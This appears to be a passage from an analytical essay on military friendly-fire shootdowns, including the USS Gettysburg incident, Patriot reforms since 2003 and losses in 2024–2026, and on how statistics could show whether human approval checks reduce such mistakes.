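The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Some sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours, and investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the team to understand what was happening. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, also reported only that tiredness may have played a role. Shift changes bring in more rested people, but on this ship the incoming sailors also knew less than those they replaced.

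The lack of joint training is better documented. The strike group had planned to sail together for ten days before the deployment, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two. One official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try another way. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning the strikes, and members of its combat information centre did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The air defence briefing for that night had not reached every unit. Poor planning of a return route had also contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003.

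The next failure was a lack of what the Navy calls "forceful backup", which means that a sailor who sees a colleague or superior about to make a mistake says so and keeps saying so until somebody responds. The investigators noted that the Navy had trained and certified this strike group to do this. The sailors did it for the third aircraft, but not for the first two.

Poor cohesion between the ships made it harder for a warning from outside the cruiser to get through. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information, and investigators found that communication among the commanders and the admiral's staff had become informal and ineffective.

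### Whether another approval would have helped

A further approval step could have been aboard the cruiser or on the carrier, and the two would have had quite different effects.

| Cause | A second approver on the cruiser | Required approval from the carrier |
|---|---|---|
| IFF and data-link faults | Little help, because both people would rely on the same faulty system | Some help, because staff there could see friendly symbols |
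| Fatigue and the shift change | Some help if the second person is rested and well briefed | Some help if the carrier's watch is in better shape |
| Too little joint training | None | Little, because the staff might still misread the cruiser's reports |
| Sailors who did not speak up | Little, because the second person might also agree too readily | More, because the cruiser could not fire without an answer |
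| Poor cohesion between ships | None | Makes the ships talk before a shot, but a slow answer could let a missile through |

The Gettysburg already had many people in its kill chain, and the captain's own team could not correct the mistake. Requiring approval from one more person in the same room would probably have added little protection.

The strike group operated under what the Navy calls command by negation. The cruiser's captain could act without asking, while the admiral's staff on the carrier watched and could overrule any action. As with Patriot's management by exception, the shot would go ahead unless a superior intervened. If the cruiser had needed the carrier's consent, inaction by the staff would have stopped the shot.

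The staff did nothing for almost five minutes that night, so a rule requiring their consent would probably have protected the second jet even if nobody on the carrier had been more alert. Whether it would have saved the first jet is less certain. The lawyer saw the friendly symbols in the same minute as the launch, and a busy staff officer told that a cruise missile was approaching might well have approved the shot before anyone looked.

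Such a rule protects friendly aircraft by delaying the cruiser's fire, but the same delay is dangerous when the target is a real missile. A radar 16 metres above the sea would first see a cruise missile flying at a height of ten metres when it was about 30 kilometres away. At 270 metres a second, the missile would hit in less than two minutes. If the carrier's staff answered within 15 seconds, the missile would still be some 25 kilometres away and the cruiser would have time to fire. If they took five minutes, the missile would have struck about three minutes before the answer came. Requiring the carrier's approval would therefore work against cruise missiles only if its staff responded much faster than they did in this case.

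Neither kind of approval deals with the fault the crew didn't know about. If the incoming shift had known that IFF was down, it could have stopped treating the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, and the ships could have agreed on another way to recognise returning jets. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, accepted part of the blame for this. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from faulty equipment and limited proficiency in the strike group, and thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

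### What the Navy changed

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, nearly the price of the jet it had lost. The work included the software problem with IFF, but the officer who described it to reporters said only that the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog across the fleet.

The Navy's surface warfare development centre led 15 training initiatives, which officials did not describe in detail. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for adding lessons from such accidents to later training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of units and commands so they could change their own policies and practices.

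The Navy also took action against individuals. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, a senior official told reporters that the measures ranged from removing sailors' watch qualifications until they requalified to starting administrative proceedings under military law. Requalification gives a sailor more training, which a reprimand does not. The captain left the ship in January 2025, which the Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy did not publish any punishment.

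The remedies that officials described in December 2025 were meant to improve the captain's information and team. Unlike the changes made to Patriot after 2003, they did not change the captain's authority or who must approve a shot. This fits the investigators' diagnosis that people in the strike group already had what they needed to prevent the shot.

The Navy can test the IFF half of this remedy by flying friendly jets towards a ship and counting how many still appear as unknown. It is much harder to test whether a junior sailor will contradict a captain during a missile attack. The shootdown happened even though the Navy had certified this strike group's sailors in that skill, which it calls forceful backup, before they sailed.

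## What the combat record since 2003 can show

By 2011 the Army had given Patriot the Weapon Safe control, and by 2017 it had added more supervision of engagement decisions. As far as the public record shows, the only friendly aircraft that governments have confirmed losing to Patriot are still the two from 2003. Judging whether the checks prevented further losses would require knowing how often Patriot has fired since, how many friendly aircraft flew past it, and what happened in the disputed cases.

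### Patriot's engagements since 2003

Patriot has seen much more combat since 2003 than it saw during the invasion of Iraq. Saudi crews began firing it at missiles from Yemen in 2015, and Ukrainian crews have used it since 2023. American crews fired it in the United Arab Emirates in 2022 and in Qatar in 2025. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, brought missile and drone attacks on countries across the Gulf.

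| Theatre | Patriot engagements | Friendly aircraft lost to Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003, American crews | 11 (established) | Two (established) |
| Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, from 2015 | Many; total unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine, from 2023 | Many; total unknown | One F-16 in August 2024 (disputed) |
| War with Iran, 2026 | Many; total unknown | None confirmed |

Public debate about the 2026 war has focused more on how many interceptors were fired than on how many engagements there were. Svan (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes that, according to CNN, American forces had used nearly 80% of their stockpile of interceptors for THAAD, a longer-range system than Patriot, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the reporting untrue. The watchdog group POGO cites estimates by Mark Cancian and Chris Park of how much of seven important munitions American forces used in 39 days.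 Even an exact count of interceptors would not give the number of engagements, because a battery often fires more than one at a target, as when two hit Lieutenant White's F/A-18.

Most of these crews also did not belong to the US Army. Saudi and Ukrainian batteries have their own rules and training, and no American air commander has to approve their shots. Their records provide some evidence about the Patriot equipment, but little about the American reforms.

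### The Ukrainian F-16

On 26 August 2024, Ukraine lost one of the F-16s it had just received during a mass Russian drone and missile attack, and the pilot, Oleksii Mes, died. Ukraine's General Staff said it lost contact as the jet approached its next target. A member of parliament, Marina Bezuhla, blamed a Patriot and "a lack of coordination between units", but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukrainian F-16 Crashes in Combat, Killing Pilot* noted that nobody had presented evidence for this.

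Unnamed officials soon contradicted each other. On 30 August, the New York Times, as relayed by Charter 97, quoted a Western official briefed on the preliminary investigation who described indications of a Patriot hit. Investigators were also considering mechanical failure and pilot error. A day later, according to the Kyiv Independent, two senior American military officials told the New York Times that friendly fire was unlikely, while The Telegraph reported early findings that pointed to a Patriot. The Ukrainian outlet 112.ua also mentions the possibility that debris from a downed Russian missile hit the jet.

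The most specific claim appeared in February 2025 in an opinion column by Jillian Kay Melchior in The Wall Street Journal. Oliynyk (2025), in *WSJ*, summarises the column as saying that a Patriot shot down the F-16, possibly because the batteries given to Ukraine had Link 16 disabled, the data link that had failed in the Gettysburg's strike group. Ukraine had not officially reported a friendly-fire loss. After the column appeared, 112.ua reported that investigators would reach final conclusions only after finishing their examinations.

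The cause therefore remains in dispute. If the column is right, the case resembles the Tornado loss, in which an isolated battery lacked information that others had, and checking the same console again might not have helped. Even proof that a Patriot hit the jet would not show whether the software misclassified it, which mode the battery was in, or whether a person approved the shot.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

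At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM) said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. CENTCOM did not name the weapon.

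The phrase suggested a missile battery on the ground, and early rumours blamed a Patriot. By the next day, people familiar with the case suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and said ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed by TWZ, said a single F/A-18 fired three missiles and brought down all three jets.

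Video of the incident fits this account, although nobody has confirmed that it is authentic. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, and damage typical of a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. Such a missile emits no radar signal, so the F-15E crews may not have known they were under attack. The pilot fires it by pulling the trigger. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable but not three.

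It is not known why the pilot would have fired. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF, but it is unclear whether the F-15Es had theirs switched on. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even if they did not, the lack of a reply would not have justified firing at aircraft that showed no hostile intent. The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before. Newdick's source wondered whether a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot then saw what he expected to see, but the source found even that hard to believe.

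Some commentators still treat the losses as a lesson about automation. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) says the consensus blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, although it also mentions the reports about the fighter. It offers no evidence that AI was involved. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blames operators working from a cluttered radar picture. The clutter could have contributed if controllers guided the fighter, but it does not explain how a pilot at close range mistook three F-15Es for enemy aircraft. No public evidence shows that an automated system classified the jets as hostile or fired at them.

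The changes made afterwards are just as unclear. Kuwait's military said that "joint technical measures were taken" but gave no details. The measures might have been new IFF codes, separate airspace for each country's fighters or something else, so outsiders cannot judge whether they address the cause.

If a pilot did fire all three missiles, the case belongs with other mistakes by people in full control of their weapons. In 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after a visual identification, killing 26 people. Human consent to each shot did not prevent this. A later review by Congress's audit office found a chain of failures in command, communication, coordination and identification, according to Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*.

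### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman after Iran's Revolutionary Guard launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. The pilot ejected, and rescuers recovered him in good condition. Two days later, Central Command said in a preliminary assessment that he had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A full investigation is still under way.

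An American official confirmed to the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the F-16 that crashed in the Strait of Hormuz (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Before the official statement, investigators' leading theory was that a second F-16 had shot it down, and the alternative was an Iranian missile, according to a New York Times report summarised in DeCamp (2026), *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*. Iranian accounts conflict with each other.

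Central Command's assessment does not identify the weapon or the type of aircraft that fired it, and does not mention automation. The shot came from an aircraft, so the loss does not belong in Patriot's record.

On the day of the assessment, the Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". Anyone compiling a record that spans this change will have to search for both terms.

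The fullest public list of American losses in the war is the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October. It lists 81 aircraft lost or damaged, and attributes only the three F-15Es to friendly fire. But at least 45 of the 81 are MQ-9 drones, which it reports as a single total without a cause for each, so it would not show whether an American missile had destroyed one.

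### How much a clean record would prove

Suppose an American unit has now fired at 15 targets in a row without hitting a friendly aircraft. In 2003, two of 11 engagements were mistakes, which is the 18% that Armed Forces Journal published. If each engagement still carried that risk, independently of the others, the chance of 15 without a mistake would be (9/11)¹⁵, or about 5%. That is just low enough, by the usual 5% threshold, to reject the hypothesis that the risk has not changed.

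This calculation treats the 18% as exact, but the 95% interval around it runs from roughly 2% to 52%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, 15 clean engagements in a row would have about a 70% chance of happening, and it would take about 130 to bring that chance down to 5%. Fisher's exact test, the standard method for such small counts, is fairer because it compares the two records and allows for the uncertainty in the first. Under this test, it takes 37 clean engagements to reach the 5% level.

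Patriot has probably passed that number many times over if one counts every country's batteries. But if one of the 37 engagements turned out to be a mistake, the probability would rise from 5% to 13%, and the difference from 2003 could easily be chance. In a sample this small, including or excluding a single disputed case like the Ukrainian F-16 can change the conclusion. The test also assumes that engagements are independent, which isn't true of twenty shots by one battalion in one night, because the same crews fire them under the same rules and with the same aircraft nearby.

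The Army introduced its reforms because 2003 went badly, and a very bad war is likely to be followed by a better one even if nobody changes anything. In 1991, before the reforms, Patriot crews in automatic mode engaged dozens of Scuds without shooting down a friendly aircraft. By the test above, a similar record now would look like evidence that Weapon Safe works.

### Counting flights instead of engagements

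The main problem with the 18% figure is that it depends on how many real missiles the enemy fires, and a longer record would not fix that. Friendly aircraft are at risk when they fly past a battery, whether or not it fires at anything else that day.

The two imaginary wars below have the same equipment, crews and rules. In both, each friendly flight near a battery has a one in 5,000 chance of being fired on by mistake.

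| | First war | Second war |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights near a battery | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Real missiles engaged | 10 | 500 |
| Expected mistaken shots | 2 | 0.2 |
| Mistaken share of all engagements | 17% | 0.04% |

Measured by friendly-fire shootdowns per engagement, the second war looks about 400 times safer, even though a pilot flying past a battery is in the same danger in both. The shift from Iraq in 2003 to the missile attacks of the 2020s could have produced this kind of apparent improvement even if the Army had changed nothing.

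The total number of flights is a better denominator, but still a rough one, because many of the 41,000 coalition flights in 2003 never came near a Patriot. At the other extreme, if every flight had passed all of the roughly 60 batteries, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, in line with the Defense Science Board's "millions", and the two losses would amount to one in 1.2 million encounters. The most useful figure lies somewhere between. It would count the flights that crossed a battery's radar sector while the battery was ready to fire, and ideally the minutes each flight spent there.

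Even with the right denominator, it would take a long record without losses to show that the rate had fallen. Two losses in 41,000 flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. A later war with 41,000 equally exposed flights would have a 14% chance of no losses if the rate had stayed at the 2003 figure and a 37% chance if the reforms had halved it, so that outcome would be only 2.7 times as likely with the improvement as without it. To reject "no change" at the 5% level, the Army would need about 142,000 flights without a loss, almost three and a half times as many as in the whole 2003 campaign.

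### Other reasons for a better record

If the rate of friendly-fire shootdowns per flight really has fallen, the human checks at the console are only one possible cause. Each of the others would show up differently in the batteries' data.

| Explanation | What would have changed | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer friendly aircraft nearby | Flights past each battery | Flight records matched to radar coverage |
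| Different threats | Wrong labels per flight | Wrong labels, sorted by the type of missile the software reported |
| Better IFF or software | Wrong labels per flight | Failed replies and wrong labels before and after each upgrade |
| Tighter engagement authority | Share of wrong labels that headquarters stops | Requests to fire, refusals and the reasons for them |
| Better checks by operators | Share that the battery's own crew stops | Consent withheld at the console, and what the operator had looked at |
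| Incomplete reporting | Only the number of accidents that become public | Investigators' files on losses without a settled cause |

The first explanation is plausible for Ukraine, which had few F-16s in 2024 and flies far fewer aircraft than the coalition did in 2003. It is weaker for the war with Iran. By 3 March 2026, 200 American fighters had taken part and carried out 2,000 strikes, according to Central Command's commander. Their routes are not public, so it is not publicly known how many of them flew past a Patriot.

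Changes in the threat since 2003 could lead a force to mislabel fewer jets as missiles but more helicopters as drones. The Defense Science Board described the Iraqi missiles of 2003 as relatively slow and short-ranged. A missile that flies 1,000 kilometres, as an Iranian one might, stays above about 2,000 metres a second after its motor burns out, compared with 1,200 for one that flies 300 kilometres. The faster missile is harder to confuse with a jet flying at 250 metres a second. Many drones, however, fly low and slowly, like a helicopter or a light aircraft.

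The effects of tighter authority and IFF Mode 5 are harder to separate from those of the operator checks because American units adopted all of them over roughly the same years. Comparing accidents before and after would measure only their combined effect. Comparing American units that received Weapon Safe or Mode 5 at different times would help, as would comparing American units with allied batteries that use the same software but do not need an American air commander's approval.

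Researchers could answer these questions much faster by studying near misses than by studying accidents. Imagine that batteries had recorded 20 friendly aircraft with wrong labels before the reforms and stopped ten of the resulting engagements, then recorded another 20 afterwards and stopped 19. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 200 times. Those 40 recorded errors would be better evidence about the checks than 100,000 flights without an accident, provided the records also showed who had stopped each shot. The records would have to come from the system itself, since crews cannot report a wrong label that nobody noticed.

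### Threats that got through

The number of friendly losses reflects only one effect of the human checks. The checks may also have stopped crews from firing at enemy missiles and drones, and those failures appear in the record as successful attacks.

Many such attacks succeeded in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's list, an Iranian attack damaged five refuelling aircraft on the ground at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and an E-3 early-warning aircraft there was hit directly. In September a strike on an air base in Jordan lightly damaged eight F-15s and severely damaged an A-10. Attacks on the two bases damaged 15 aircraft in total, compared with three destroyed by friendly fire, although the eight F-15s soon returned to service.

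None of this shows that anyone held fire too long. A missile can reach a base because no radar detected it, the interceptor missed, the battery had run out of interceptors, or a commander was saving them. The reported shortages make the last two explanations more plausible in 2026 than in 2003. A loss counts against the checks only if the crew had a track and could have fired, but waited because it doubted that the target was hostile or lacked permission.

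Investigators could sort attacks this way if they knew when each threat qualified for engagement, when each request and approval came, and how many interceptors were ready. They would also need to know whether an earlier shot would have worked, which a simulation could estimate.

Each kind of failure can make the other more likely. In 2003, an E-3's crew had correctly identified the two F/A-18s. If hesitation lets a missile disable an E-3, Patriot crews lose one of their few independent ways to learn that a label is wrong.
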